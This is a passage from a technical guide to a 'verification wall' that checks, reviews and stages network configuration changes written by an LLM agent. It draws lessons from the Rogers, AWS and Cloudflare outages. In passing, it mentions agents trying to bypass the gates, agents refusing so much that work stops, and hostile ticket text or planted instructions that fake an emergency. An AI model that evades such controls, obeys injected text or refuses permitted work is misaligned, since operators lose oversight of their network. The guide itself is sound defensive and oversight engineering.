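The earlier successes were weak evidence about what deleting this filter would do. A wall could make the same mistake by treating a change as familiar because the project is familiar or because the same agent has had 200 diffs approved. The wall should judge novelty by what the diff does, such as removing a route filter.

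In their draft framework for network agents, Cui and colleagues propose a risk level based on the scope of the change, the type of operation, the sensitivity of the policy, the model's confidence and how often operators have rolled back changes. The last two factors need care because the model supplies its own confidence score, and a record of few rollbacks could lower the risk level, just as earlier successes did at Rogers. A cautious team would let these two factors raise the risk level but never lower it.

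Rogers could also have prevented the outage without a better risk score. Xona Partners found that the core routers did not limit how much routing data they accepted. A verification wall with an invariant capping the number of routes each core router receives could have stopped the deletion, whatever its risk level.

### What the reviewer should receive

A reviewer who gets the agent's chat history has to search it for the facts. Bilal and colleagues instead define a review bundle with six parts:

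R = (Δ, Pre, Checks, Canary, Rollback, Ptrs(E))

These are the diff, its preconditions, the completed checks, the rollout plan, the conditions and steps for rolling back, and pointers to the evidence. (A canary is a small first stage of a rollout that shows whether the change works before the rest follows.) For diff 4 with low coverage, the bundle could look like this:

```
request         let 10.1.7.20 reach the payment servers on port 443
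effect          10.1.7.20 gets in on TCP port 443; no other traffic changes
diff            D, server-facing list, position 1
                + permit TCP port 443 from 10.1.7.20
preconditions   3 entries in the list; entry 2 is the deny rule
checks          policy, reach, isolate, waypoint: all passed
reason to ask   risk 0.36; tests exercise little of what the diff touches
rollout         D only, then 15 minutes of observation
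roll back if    10.1.7.10 loses access or an unapproved address gets in
evidence        D's list as read at 21:40; the payments team's approval
```

The request and the effect are additions to the survey's six parts, and an experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports them. They gave 80 volunteers 12 agent actions each to approve or deny. Half of the actions were harmless, and the other half broke a restriction the user had set. In a typical case, the agent asks to send a file to an approved recipient, but it built the file earlier from data that the user had said must not leave. Each participant used one of four displays:

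| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action and its arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information was clearly associated with fewer unsafe approvals, but the benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last two displays differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The researchers did not preregister the analysis, and none of the tasks involved networks. It still makes sense to put the proposed change's effect near the top of the bundle, and to take it from the verifier's comparison rather than the agent's summary.

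### How well people approve

Cui and colleagues argue that human review is necessary because a configuration can have valid syntax and still be unsafe. It may be based on old telemetry or a misreading of local policy, affect the wrong service, or conflict with a maintenance window. People may also know things that are not in any document or measurement, such as an exception for one customer or how much risk the company accepts.

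A program can check several of these points more reliably than a person can. The wall already compares the time with the permitted window and takes its own snapshot. Human review is most useful for the unwritten knowledge, so the bundle should include direct questions about it. A reviewer will probably answer "Is anyone else working on D tonight?" more carefully than "Approve?"

The main objection to asking a person is that people approve too readily, especially when requests are frequent. Cui and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with time pressure and when to require a second approval. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions even with the best display. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of the 238 prompts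 (40.3%) in which an agent was about to exceed its task.

Too many approval prompts can lead users to stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched to automatic approval, some to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

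The closest evidence from IT change management concerns change advisory boards, the committees that review major changes. The FCA found that these boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some rejected none in 2019. It questions whether such boards provide much assurance. The approval rate alone doesn't settle this, because more than 96% of the major changes that firms made caused no incident, so a board that approved nearly everything would usually be right. Judging the boards would require knowing whether they rejected the harmful changes, which the figures don't show.

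A required review may also fail to happen. In February 2024, a misconfigured network element caused an outage at the US operator AT&T. Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T’s February outage, impact on FirstNet* quotes the US regulator's finding that the configuration did not conform to AT&T's own procedures, which require peer review. A wall can enforce review by having the executor reject any diff without a signed approval.

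*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated reviewers who became more likely to approve with every prompt in a session. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were important, and the best policy for when to ask depended on the assumed rate of fatigue. This favours a wall that requests one review per diff rather than one per command, with a threshold that leaves engineers time to read each bundle. If too many diffs exceed the threshold, the team should improve its tests or give the agent less work before raising it.

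A long run of approvals is not a good reason to raise it either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure instead of trust. A system that learned from those decisions would become more permissive if tired reviewers approved more changes.

### Emergencies

Denial is a safe default only while the network works. When card payments are already failing, every minute of review has a cost. Waiting for a reviewer is worthwhile if

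p × H > d × L,

where p is the probability that the reviewer stops a harmful diff that passed the gates, H is the damage that diff would do, d is the delay in hours and L is the loss per hour. Suppose p is 1%, H is $500,000 and the review takes half an hour. The left side is $5,000. If the outage costs $20,000 an hour, the right side is $10,000, and the team should skip the review. If the request concerns a monitoring host that can wait, L is close to zero and the review is worth having. These figures are invented, but they show why urgency is a reason to skip human review before automatic checks, which often take only minutes.

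Ordinary invariant checks can block a repair, though. Suppose somebody accidentally deletes D's permit lines for both approved hosts, and the agent has a diff that restores 10.1.7.10 but not yet 10.1.7.20. The reach rule for 10.1.7.20 still fails after the change, so the wall would deny the diff. For emergencies, the team can write a different condition in advance:

Broken(x ⊕ a) ⊊ Broken(x)

Broken(x) is the set of packets that violate an invariant in network state x. To meet the condition, a diff must repair some violations and add none. The partial repair passes, but a diff that restored access by admitting every user would fail.

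A team can also agree on a narrow list of actions before anything breaks and let the agent carry them out in a closed loop, with the signed log that Bilal and colleagues require. On the company network, one entry could be:

```
action    restore a permit line on D for an address on the approved list
trigger   D's drop counters and a test connection both show the loss
limits    port 443 only; one line at a time; three times a day
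waived    change window, approval of the exact diff, risk review
kept      all other policy checks, invariants or the emergency condition
```

The payments team has already decided who may have access, so the agent only restores what the team approved. The trigger needs two independent signals because false telemetry could otherwise start the action. If the agent has to restore the same line every week, an engineer should find out what keeps deleting it.

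No list covers every failure, and the wall itself may be down. For those cases a team needs an emergency override, which lets a named engineer change devices through the emergency account:

| | Pre-approved action | Emergency override |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The agent, after the trigger | A named engineer |
| Scope | One kind of change on listed devices | Whatever the emergency account permits |
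| Checks before the write | Almost all | Only those that still work |
| Best for | Failures the team foresaw | Unforeseen failures |
| Main danger | A false trigger | A second mistake under pressure |

The agent must not be able to invoke the override, since an attacker could plant an instruction that fakes an emergency. People can also overuse the emergency label. The FCA found that emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes, but almost 20% at some firms. Only 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. This doesn't show that skipping checks is safe, because the FCA's figures don't separate the changes that skipped checks from those that went through them faster. The FCA also suggests that firms may not have recorded a new incident when one was already open.

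A log makes an override visible but doesn't prevent damage, so pre-approved actions are better wherever they fit. The log should record the engineer, the reason and every command, and it should be on a machine that the emergency account can't alter. The account's access should expire after an hour or so. The wall then takes a new snapshot and tests every invariant, and until they all hold, it should accept only repairs from the agent on the devices the engineer changed.

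## Apply the change in stages and be ready to undo it

The gate approves a diff based on a snapshot of the network, but the executor applies the diff minutes or hours later. By then, somebody may have edited a router, a cable may have failed, or a neighbour may have announced a new route. In the gate function's notation, the wall tested I(x ⊕ a), but users' traffic depends on I(x′ ⊕ a), where x′ is the state of the network when the executor applies the diff.

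### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

The "requires" field in the typed diff catches a late edit to D's access list but not a change on another device. Suppose two engineers submit changes to OSPF costs on the same evening. One edits W and the other edits C2:

| Changes in place | Cost from A to D through W | Cost through C2 | Path of the payment traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 | Through W |
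| W–D raised from 10 to 25 | 45 | 50 | Through W |
| C2–D lowered from 10 to 1 | 30 | 41 | Through W |
| Both | 45 | 41 | Through C2 |

Each change on its own satisfies the rule that user traffic to the payment servers must cross the firewall, but the two together break it. If the wall tests both diffs against the same snapshot, it allows both, and comparing each edited device with its old configuration shows nothing unexpected.

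### Tie the approval to the snapshot

The wall already signs the exact lines of an approved diff together with an expiry time. It should also sign a fingerprint of the snapshot. A fingerprint (or cryptographic hash) is a short string that a program computes from a text, and changing a single character of the text gives a different string. For diff 4, the single permit line at the top of D's list, the approval could look like this:

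```
diff        fingerprint 7c1e...
snapshot    fingerprint b290..., taken at 22:04
rules       version 41
expires     22:30
```

Just before the write, the wall takes a new snapshot and the executor compares its fingerprint with the signed one. If they differ, the diff goes back for a full check. In the OSPF example, the first change alters the fingerprint, so the wall tests the second one again and finds the violated rule.

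The fingerprint should cover every device's configuration, the working links and the routes learned from outside the network. It has to leave out packet counters and clocks, or no two snapshots would match. In a large network, outside routes change all the time, so the wall can rerun its checks when only those routes differ and reserve a stricter response for changes to a configuration that nobody was supposed to edit.

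On a busy network, comparing fingerprints isn't enough, because a diff may never be applied. If other changes arrive at random, averaging six an hour, and checking and applying a diff takes ten minutes, the chance that nothing changes in the meantime is e⁻¹, or 37%. Putting the diffs in a queue solves this problem. While the executor is applying the first diff, the wall can test the second against x ⊕ a, the network as it will be after the first. If the first diff fails and the executor undoes it, the wall has to test the second again.

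A queue controls only the changes that go through the wall. A lock on the device also blocks changes by an engineer who logs in directly, but neither can prevent a cable from failing. The wall therefore has to test the invariants again after the write.

### An outdated check at AWS

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, had an outage in October 2025 because a program relied on an old check. As AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains, the fault was in the automation that manages DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. DNS translates names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which addresses belong to each name. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. The failure went like this:

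1. One Enactor checked, once, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them to every name.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The other Enactor started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. It deleted the old plan that was now in use, and the name lost all its addresses.
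5. The deletion left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

New connections to DynamoDB in the region began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., but problems in other services lasted until the afternoon.

Each Enactor made its updates as transactions, which prevented two of them from leaving a mixture of two plans under one name but did not prevent one from installing an outdated plan. The Enactor needed to compare plan numbers in the same transaction as the write, so that it replaced a plan only with a newer one. For a verification wall, this means comparing fingerprints immediately before writing to each device, instead of once at the start of a long job. A rule against empty records for names in use could also have blocked the deletion, whatever order the programs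 ran in. AWS disabled both programs worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans.

### Commit with a timer

For a single device, NETCONF supplies most of what the executor needs. Enns (2011), in *NETCONF Protocol*, the standard also known as RFC 6241, distinguishes the running configuration, which the device obeys, from a candidate configuration, a full working copy that has no effect until somebody commits it. The executor could apply diff 4 like this:

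1. Lock the running and the candidate configuration on D. D then rejects changes from other programs and from people at the command line.
2. Take the new snapshot and compare the fingerprints. Doing this before locking would leave a gap in which somebody could still edit D.
3. Add the permit line to the candidate.
4. Ask D to validate the candidate, then read it back and compare it with the configuration that the verifier tested.
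5. Commit with a timer of 120 seconds. D starts using the new configuration.
6. Test the management connection, the access of both approved hosts, and an address that D should block.
7. If the tests pass, send a second commit to confirm the change. If they fail, cancel it.
8. Save the configuration for the next restart, if D stores that separately, and release the locks.

If no confirmation arrives in time (600 seconds by default), D restores the old configuration. The timer runs on D, so this works even if the change cuts off the executor. D also restores the old configuration if it restarts or the executor's session ends before the confirmation. The executor can prevent a lost session from triggering the rollback by giving D a token that lets a later session confirm the change, but it shouldn't do that for a change that might affect management access.

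Both locks are necessary. Enns warns that if the running configuration is unlocked, another session could commit a half-finished access list from the candidate, which could leave the device insecure or unreachable. *NETCONF Private Candidates* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, similarly describes how one program may unwittingly commit another's edits when several share a candidate.

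The standard requires a device that offers "validate" to check at least for syntax errors. The check may also find missing parameters or references to something undefined. It examines one device's configuration and doesn't compute where packets will go, so diff 2, which opens the payment servers to every user, would pass.

The timer can also fail through misuse. A script that confirms the commit as soon as D accepts it disables the protection. The management test should open a new connection, since an existing one may keep working under a filter that blocks new ones. The timer has to run longer than the tests, or D will undo a good change before they finish.

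The review bundle for diff 4 specified 15 minutes of observation. Holding the locks that long would block everyone else's work on D, and Enns intends locks to be short. The executor can run the quick tests under the timer, confirm the change, release the locks, and keep an ordinary undo diff ready for the rest of the 15 minutes.

### Devices without a candidate configuration

The candidate configuration and the timer are optional in NETCONF, and a device announces which optional features it supports when a session opens. Support can also vary by operation. For example, IP Infusion's *Supported Operations* lists copying the running configuration to the startup configuration, but not copying the candidate there. The executor should read the announcement and refuse any change whose rollout plan needs a feature the device doesn't support.

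Without a candidate configuration, edits go straight into the running configuration. By default, the device stops at the first error, which may leave the earlier lines in place. Some devices can undo the whole edit on an error, but only if they detect the error. Enns suggests saving a copy of the running configuration first and reloading it if the change fails. Reloading requires a working connection, which a bad change may break.

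Access lists show how much the method of editing matters. Suppose an old script changes D's list by deleting it and entering it again, line by line:

```
delete list server-facing
create list server-facing
   permit TCP port 443 from 10.1.7.20
   permit TCP port 443 from 10.1.7.10
   deny everything else to 10.2.5.0/24
   permit the rest
```

After the first command, D's interface refers to a list that doesn't exist. If D's software treats a missing list as "no filter", the payment servers are open to all 65,536 user addresses until the new lines take effect. If it blocks everything, the approved users lose access. Other software might reject the deletion. The team has to look this up in the manual for its device and software version, and test it on a spare device or in an emulation.

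With a candidate configuration, D replaces the old list with the finished one in a single commit. If D can't apply every line, the standard requires it to leave the running configuration unchanged. But the standard doesn't specify how the device updates its forwarding chips, so there could still be a brief gap in the hardware, which is worth testing for.

A team can also avoid most of the danger on a simpler device. If the device can insert one line into an existing list, the executor can add the line while the rest of the list stays in force. Otherwise, the executor can enter the complete new list under a different name and then point the interface to it with one command.

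### Several devices and unsafe intermediate states

Bilal and colleagues say that finding the new configuration is only part of the problem in changing a network, and that the real challenge is deploying it without temporary violations. An atomic commit, which applies all of its lines or none, works for one device. Enns calls complete transactions across several devices "prohibitively expensive". The practical substitute is to lock all the devices, load and validate every candidate configuration, commit, test, and restore the old configurations everywhere if any step fails. Even if the executor sends all the commits in the same second, the devices will finish at different moments.

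Suppose the company wants to move the payment filter from D to the firewall W. The change adds the access list on W and removes it from D. With all links working, there are four possible states:

| W | D | Access to the payment servers |
|---|---|---|
| No list | List | Approved users only |
| List | List | Approved users only |
| List | No list | Approved users only |
| No list | No list | All users |

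If D finishes first, the servers are open until W finishes too. A verifier that tests only the old network and the new one would miss this, because both are safe. The timers can cause the same failure later if the executor confirms the change on D and then loses its connection to W, because W then reverts to having no list. The executor should therefore commit, test and confirm the change on W before it changes D. To undo the move, it has to restore D's list first.

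If each of n devices has either changed or not, there are 2ⁿ possible states, or 1,024 for ten devices. Changing the ten devices one at a time in a fixed order leaves only 11 states, including the first and the last, which a verifier can easily test. Finding a good order is harder, because ten devices can be changed in more than 3.6 million orders. Snowcap, a tool that Schneider, Birkner and Vanbever published in 2021, searches for a good one. When an order breaks a rule, Snowcap works out which commands conflict and avoids that arrangement in later attempts.

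Sometimes no order of changes avoids an interruption. If two routers use a shared key to authenticate their OSPF messages, changing the key on either one breaks their connection until the other changes too. If the routers can accept two keys at once, the agent can avoid this by adding the new key on both, switching both to it, and then removing the old one.

Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues (2012) developed this idea for forwarding rules in *Abstractions for Network Update*. Their method installs the new rules on every switch alongside the old ones, but the new rules match only packets that carry a new version number. Edge switches then start stamping arriving packets with that number. Once the last old packets have left the network, the method can delete the old rules. Each packet follows only the old rules or only the new ones, so any property of packet paths that holds in both versions,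 such as crossing the firewall, also holds for every packet during the update.

The method needs space for two sets of rules during the change and assumes a controller that can write forwarding rules and version numbers directly. Most ordinary routers compute their own tables through OSPF and BGP, so a tested order of small steps is more realistic for them. After each step, the executor has to wait until the routing tables stop changing. Asadli and colleagues point out that live routing tables and packet traces could help reveal temporary faults and performance problems that static analysis can't diagnose, which is a good reason to test the real network between steps.

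### Stages and health signals

A diff that changes many devices should go to a few of them first, a stage called the canary. Bilal and colleagues include the rules for the canary and for rollback among the gates that an agent must not be able to bypass.

The choice of canaries matters more than their number. Suppose a change crashes only routers that use a particular feature, and 5% of the routers in a large network use it. Two routers chosen at random have a 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, chance of including at least one that uses the feature. Raising that chance to 95% would take 59 random canaries. Picking one router for each combination of manufacturer, software version and role is likely to find the fault with far fewer.

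Staging also can't contain some control-plane errors. When router A announced the mistyped range 10.2.5.0/25, every other router redirected traffic, even though the change touched only A. A canary limits how many devices the executor edits, but it can't stop a bad route from spreading to other devices. Routing changes therefore need limits on the number and range of routes that each neighbour accepts.

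The team should choose the health signals and their thresholds before the rollout, when nobody is tempted to explain a bad reading away:

| Signal | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| New management connection to each changed device | The executor is about to lose control |
| Test connections that should succeed | Lost access |
| Test connections that should fail | Unwanted access |
| Real forwarding tables compared with the predicted ones | A difference between the model and the devices |
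| Processor load, memory and number of routes | A router close to crashing |
| Link load and failed payments | Congestion that the verifier doesn't model |

Testers can easily forget to check that the network still blocks the connections it should. Opening the payment servers to everyone causes no errors, so a dashboard of error rates would not reveal the mistake. Missing data should count as a failed test, since a device that has stopped sending measurements may be the one with the problem.

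Automatic reactions to health signals can also do damage. In the AWS outage, health checks began to fail on working load balancers because the system had put new servers into service before their network configuration arrived. The automation removed healthy capacity, put it back when the next check passed, and removed it again. Engineers had to switch off part of the automation to recover. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way. An executor needs similar limits. It could wait for several bad readings in a row when a signal is noisy, undo the change once, and then call an engineer instead of trying the diff again.

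### A faulty file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out unwanted bots. On 18 November 2025, a file that its software uses to recognise them caused the company's worst outage since 2019, according to Cloudflare (2025). A database query generated the file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in its network. The file normally had about 60 entries, but a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows, which pushed the file past the software's limit of 200. The software failed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

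Cloudflare was changing its database cluster one part at a time. But the file went to the whole network at once, so even a small stage of the database change could break all of it. The gradual change also made the fault harder to find, and engineers first suspected an attack. Every five minutes, the query ran on either an updated or an old part of the cluster, so the network received a bad file, recovered with a good one, and failed again.

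The first errors reached customers before 11:30 UTC. At 14:24 the engineers stopped the distribution of new files, and by 14:30 an earlier version of the file had restored most traffic. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

Cloudflare has reason to send this file out quickly, because attackers change their methods all the time. But counting the entries before publication would have taken almost no time, and machines could have kept running if they had kept the last working file when a new one failed to load. The company's planned improvements include checking the files it generates as strictly as user input, and adding more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network. If an agent may edit a database or template from which another program generates configurations, a verification wall has to treat the generated files as part of the agent's write, and check and stage them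 too.

### Rogers loses access to its own routers

Deleting a route filter caused the Rogers outage of July 2022. Xona Partners put the deletion at 4:43 a.m. The core routers began to fail within two minutes, but Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause.

Much of that delay came from Rogers managing its routers through a network that relied on the same core. When the core failed, engineers working remotely could no longer reach them. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Rogers had to send people to the sites, and because staff phones used the Rogers network too, it had to send them SIM cards from competitors. The engineers didn't have the failed routers' error logs at first, and they didn't know which of several changes from the same maintenance window to undo. They concentrated on the core routers, although the deleted filter had been on the distribution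 routers, which connect the core to the rest of the network.

Rogers had not configured automatic rollback on either type of router. Xona Partners think it is unclear whether rollback would have helped on the distribution routers. A ten-minute timer would have restored the filter about eight minutes after the core began to fail, and the crashed routers would still have had to recover. A shorter timer might have helped more, but the route limit that the core lacked would have been more reliable than a timer of either length.

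A network team can prepare for this kind of failure by giving the executor and the emergency workstation a separate path to every device, with its own equipment and an outside connection. The team should test that path with the main network switched off, since a hidden dependency on the main network may not show up otherwise. If the executor applies one change at a time and logs each write, engineers can also see what to undo first.

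None of these three outages involved a language-model agent. Staff made the edit that caused the Rogers outage, and conventional automation spread the damage at AWS and Cloudflare. Attributing a newer outage to an agent would require an equally detailed account from the operator. In November 2026, systems at Microsoft, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration failed within days of each other. In *Eight outages in six days*, Nandlall (2026) considers a coordinated attack and accelerating software changes as possible causes, but the timing alone is not enough to tell whether an agent made any of the changes.

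### What undoing a change can restore

The executor can undo a change by restoring the device's whole old configuration or by applying the reverse of the diff. Restoring the whole configuration is simple and works well in the first minutes, while the lock still keeps others out. Later, it can erase changes other people have made since. Suppose the payments team withdraws 10.1.7.10's access half an hour after diff 4 goes live, and the executor then has to undo diff 4. Restoring D's old configuration would bring back the permit line for 10.1.7.10, while deleting only the line that diff 4 inserted would leave the access withdrawn. The executor should find that line by its content, because later edits may have moved it.

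An undo diff is also a change, so the wall should test it before the rollout starts and again if the network has changed since. If the network is already broken, the undo diff may not satisfy every invariant, but it can still pass under the emergency condition, which requires a change to repair some violations and add none. A timer on the device restores the old configuration without going through the wall, so the wall should take a new snapshot whenever a timer expires.

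Even a perfect rollback can't undo some damage. If an unapproved user copied payment records while the filter was missing, restoring the filter doesn't undo the copying. The wall should report the period without the filter as a possible breach, including the times and the packet classes that had access.

Restoring the configuration may not restore the service. Once AWS had repaired its DNS records, the system that manages its physical servers had so much work waiting that tasks expired before it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers had to limit new work and restart parts of the system. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard after the good file was in place. Rogers had learned from an outage in April 2021 that millions of phones reconnecting at once can overload a mobile network, so this time it let them back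 on gradually.

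## Test the wall before relying on it

A team that has built every part of a wall still doesn't know how many harmful changes the wall would allow. The rules may have gaps, the verifier may misinterpret a command, and a rollback may come too late. To estimate the combined effect of these failures, the team can test the wall on diffs with known effects, at first without access to live devices.

Before the first test, the team has to define "harmful" independently of the wall's verdicts. If the wall's own verifier also labelled the test diffs, its errors would never appear in the results. On the company network, a harmful diff could be one that cuts off an approved user, admits an unapproved one, routes payment traffic around firewall W, or makes a device unreachable. An engineer who hasn't seen the wall's verdict should use this definition to label each test diff, based on an emulated network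 or the record of what happened after the change.

### Replay past changes

The easiest way to test the wall is to replay the team's past changes. For each one, the wall receives the diff, along with the configurations, working links and outside routes as they were just before the change, and returns a verdict. The replay should include every change that caused an incident or that engineers had to undo, plus a random sample of the others.

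The history may label some changes wrongly. For example, a change that opened the payment servers to everyone could be recorded as a success because nobody complained. When the wall denies a supposedly harmless change, an engineer should read the counterexample before counting the denial as a false refusal.

The team should also leave out of the test any change that it used to write its rules. If a team caps the number of routes after reading about the Rogers outage, its wall will stop the Rogers change, but this shows only that the cap works. Bilal and colleagues recommend splitting test data by date and checking it for near-duplicates, because incident records contain many recurring alerts and repeated procedures.

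Even a careful replay of old changes is too easy a test, because people wrote and reviewed those changes. The history therefore leaves out the worst drafts and contains no mistakes made by an agent.

### Plant faults in correct diffs

Planted faults supply the harmful diffs that the history lacks. The team starts with a correct diff, such as diff 4 (the single permit line for the monitoring host at the top of D's list), and damages it or its approval in a known way:

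| Planted fault | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| The permit line goes below the deny line | The reach rule |
| The line permits all of 10.1.0.0/16 | The isolation rule |
| The diff also deletes the line for 10.1.7.10 | The comparison of traffic before and after |
| The diff contains a command the parser doesn't support | The rule against uninterpreted lines |
| Somebody edits D's list after the approval | The snapshot fingerprint |
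| One character of the diff changes after the approval | The signature |

The last two faults test the executor, which a test of the verifier alone would miss.

Some alterations do no harm. If the permit line goes second instead of first, it is still above the deny line, and D treats each packet the same way under either order. The team should remove such cases from the harmful set, or it will count correct approvals as false acceptances.

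Testers can check how the agent handles planted instructions by giving it the same ticket twice, once clean and once with hostile text in the body. Bilal and colleagues suggest reporting how often the attack succeeds, how many attempts to bypass the gates are unsuccessful, and how often the agent refuses so much that work stops.

A wall that scores well on planted faults may still miss the agent's own mistakes. Engineers plant the faults they can think of, and they have probably written rules for the same ones. A planted fault is also usually one wrong detail in an otherwise correct diff, but an agent that has misunderstood the network may write several lines that are consistent with each other and all wrong. After the wall has denied a few of the agent's changes, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones the checks don't catch.

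To get more realistic faults, the team can run the agent on old tickets, have engineers label its diffs, and test the wall on the harmful ones. It should report this result separately from the result for planted faults. If the wall stopped 98% of the planted faults but only 80% of the agent's own, the 80% figure would be the better guide to live operation.

### Run the wall alongside human review

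Next, the wall processes new requests as they arrive, but its executor has no account on any live device. Engineers review each diff as usual, but they should decide before they see the wall's verdict, since it might influence them. The existing change process then applies the diffs they approve.

The team should re-examine every diff on which the wall and the reviewer disagree, because either could be wrong. It should also examine a random sample of the diffs on which they agree, because a reviewer who relies on the same incomplete rules as the wall may approve the same harmful diff.

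Tests of commit timers, staged rollouts and rollback belong on a separate network, not in this stage. Bilal and colleagues rank test settings from least to most realistic: fixed questions, replayed tool calls, sandboxes, running testbeds, and small live rollouts with rollback. They consider these live rollouts essential for any agent with execute tools.

### Allow one narrow class of writes

The first live writes should belong to a class of changes that the rules cover well and that the executor can undo quickly. On the company network, it could be this:

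```
class      insert one permit line into D's server-facing list
limits     TCP port 443; one address, already on the approved list
at first   an engineer approves every diff
later      the wall decides alone, up to five times a day
stop if    the wall allows a harmful diff, or
           any write reaches a device by another path
```

The team should write the stop conditions before the trial, when it has no results to defend. If one of the conditions is met, the wall goes back to running without write authority until someone finds the cause.

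Good results apply only to the class of change that was tested. Three hundred successful permit lines are no evidence that the wall can check a change to an OSPF cost, so each new class has to start at the parallel stage. A new model for the agent, a new version of the verifier or new router software can also change the error rates. The team should keep the replayed changes and planted faults as a permanent test and run it after each of these updates.

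### What to record

| Record | How to count it |
|---|---|
| False acceptances | Harmful diffs allowed, out of all harmful diffs |
| False refusals | Harmless diffs denied, out of all harmless diffs |
| Reason for each denial | The gate, the rule and the counterexample, or "no answer" |
| Writes outside the permitted path | Attempts and successes separately, from the devices' own logs |
| Time per check | The median, the slowest 5% and the number of timeouts |

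The "no answer" entries matter because the wall denies a diff when a check times out. A verifier that timed out on every harmful diff would appear to catch all of them. If it later became fast enough to finish those checks, it would approve any harmful diffs it misjudged.

In live operation, the wall can stop at the first failed check. During tests it should run every check, so the team can see which faults only one of them catches. If a fault like that is serious, the check that catches it needs a backup. A check that catches nothing the others miss may not be worth its running time.

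Attempted writes outside the permitted path tell the team something about the agent, and successful ones reveal a hole in the wall.

The rates of false alarms and missed bugs need separate figures. GhostBuster, a system in SIGCOMM's *Program Details* for August 2026, checks whether the BGP messages a router sends could have resulted from the messages it received. In simulated networks, it raised no false alarms and detected over 60% of the real bugs. A reader who saw only the first result could think the system was almost perfect, although it may miss more than a third of the bugs.

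### How many accepted changes are harmful

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 diffs, of which 100 are harmful. The wall catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 4% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way with real ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 5 | 864 | 869 |
| Denied | 95 | 36 | 131 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

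Of the 869 changes the wall accepts, 5 (about 0.6%) are harmful. Without the wall, 10% would be harmful. The wall is right in 95.9% of the 1,000 cases, but this figure isn't much use, because a wall that allowed every change would be right in 90% of them.

The 0.6% also depends on the agent. If h is the share of submitted diffs that are harmful, m the share of harmful diffs that the wall misses, and r the share of harmless diffs that it refuses, then the harmful share of accepted changes is

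hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − r)).

With m = 5% and r = 4% throughout, the results for a better and a worse agent are very different:

| Harmful diffs per 1,000 | Harmful share of accepted changes | Harmless share of denials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 27% |
| 500 | 5.0% | 4% |

With a very good agent, most denials are mistakes, even though the wall hasn't changed. Engineers who see four wrong denials out of five may look for ways around the wall. The team can reduce that risk by lowering the wall's false refusal rate as the agent improves.

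Even a small percentage of harmful changes can do a lot of damage on a large network. *A Reliable Network Management Workflow System at Scale*, which presents Meta's network management system, puts the number of configuration changes on a very large provider's network at thousands a day. At 0.6%, every 1,000 accepted changes would include about six harmful ones. The percentage doesn't show how harmful each change is. One of the six might close a port that nobody uses, while another exposes the payment servers. The record should therefore describe what each falsely accepted change would have done.

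### How many tests are enough

Suppose the wall denies all 300 harmful diffs in a test. Its true false acceptance rate could still be close to 1%. If the wall misses each harmful diff with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it misses none of 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this is 4.9%, so a wall with that rate would pass the test about once in 20 attempts. The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the p for which

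(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.99%.

If the wall catches every harmful diff in the test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of diffs. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmful diffs without a miss. If the wall missed one of 300, the upper limit would rise from about 1% to about 1.6%.

All 300 diffs have to be harmful, because harmless ones provide no information about false acceptances. Real changes produce harmful diffs slowly. A large operator makes on the order of 100 manual configuration updates a week, according to Ding's *Towards Intelligent Network Configuration Management with LLMs*. If 1.6% of them caused incidents, the share that the UK's financial regulator found among technology changes, collecting 300 harmful changes would take more than three and a half years. Most teams will therefore have to rely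 on planted faults for the bulk of the test, despite their limitations.

The tests also have to be independent, and planted faults often aren't. A script can turn ten kinds of fault into 300 diffs by changing the addresses. If the wall either catches every version of a fault or misses every version, those 300 diffs count as only ten tests. Even if the wall catches all ten kinds, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, so testing 30 different kinds of fault is better than testing 30 versions of each of ten kinds.

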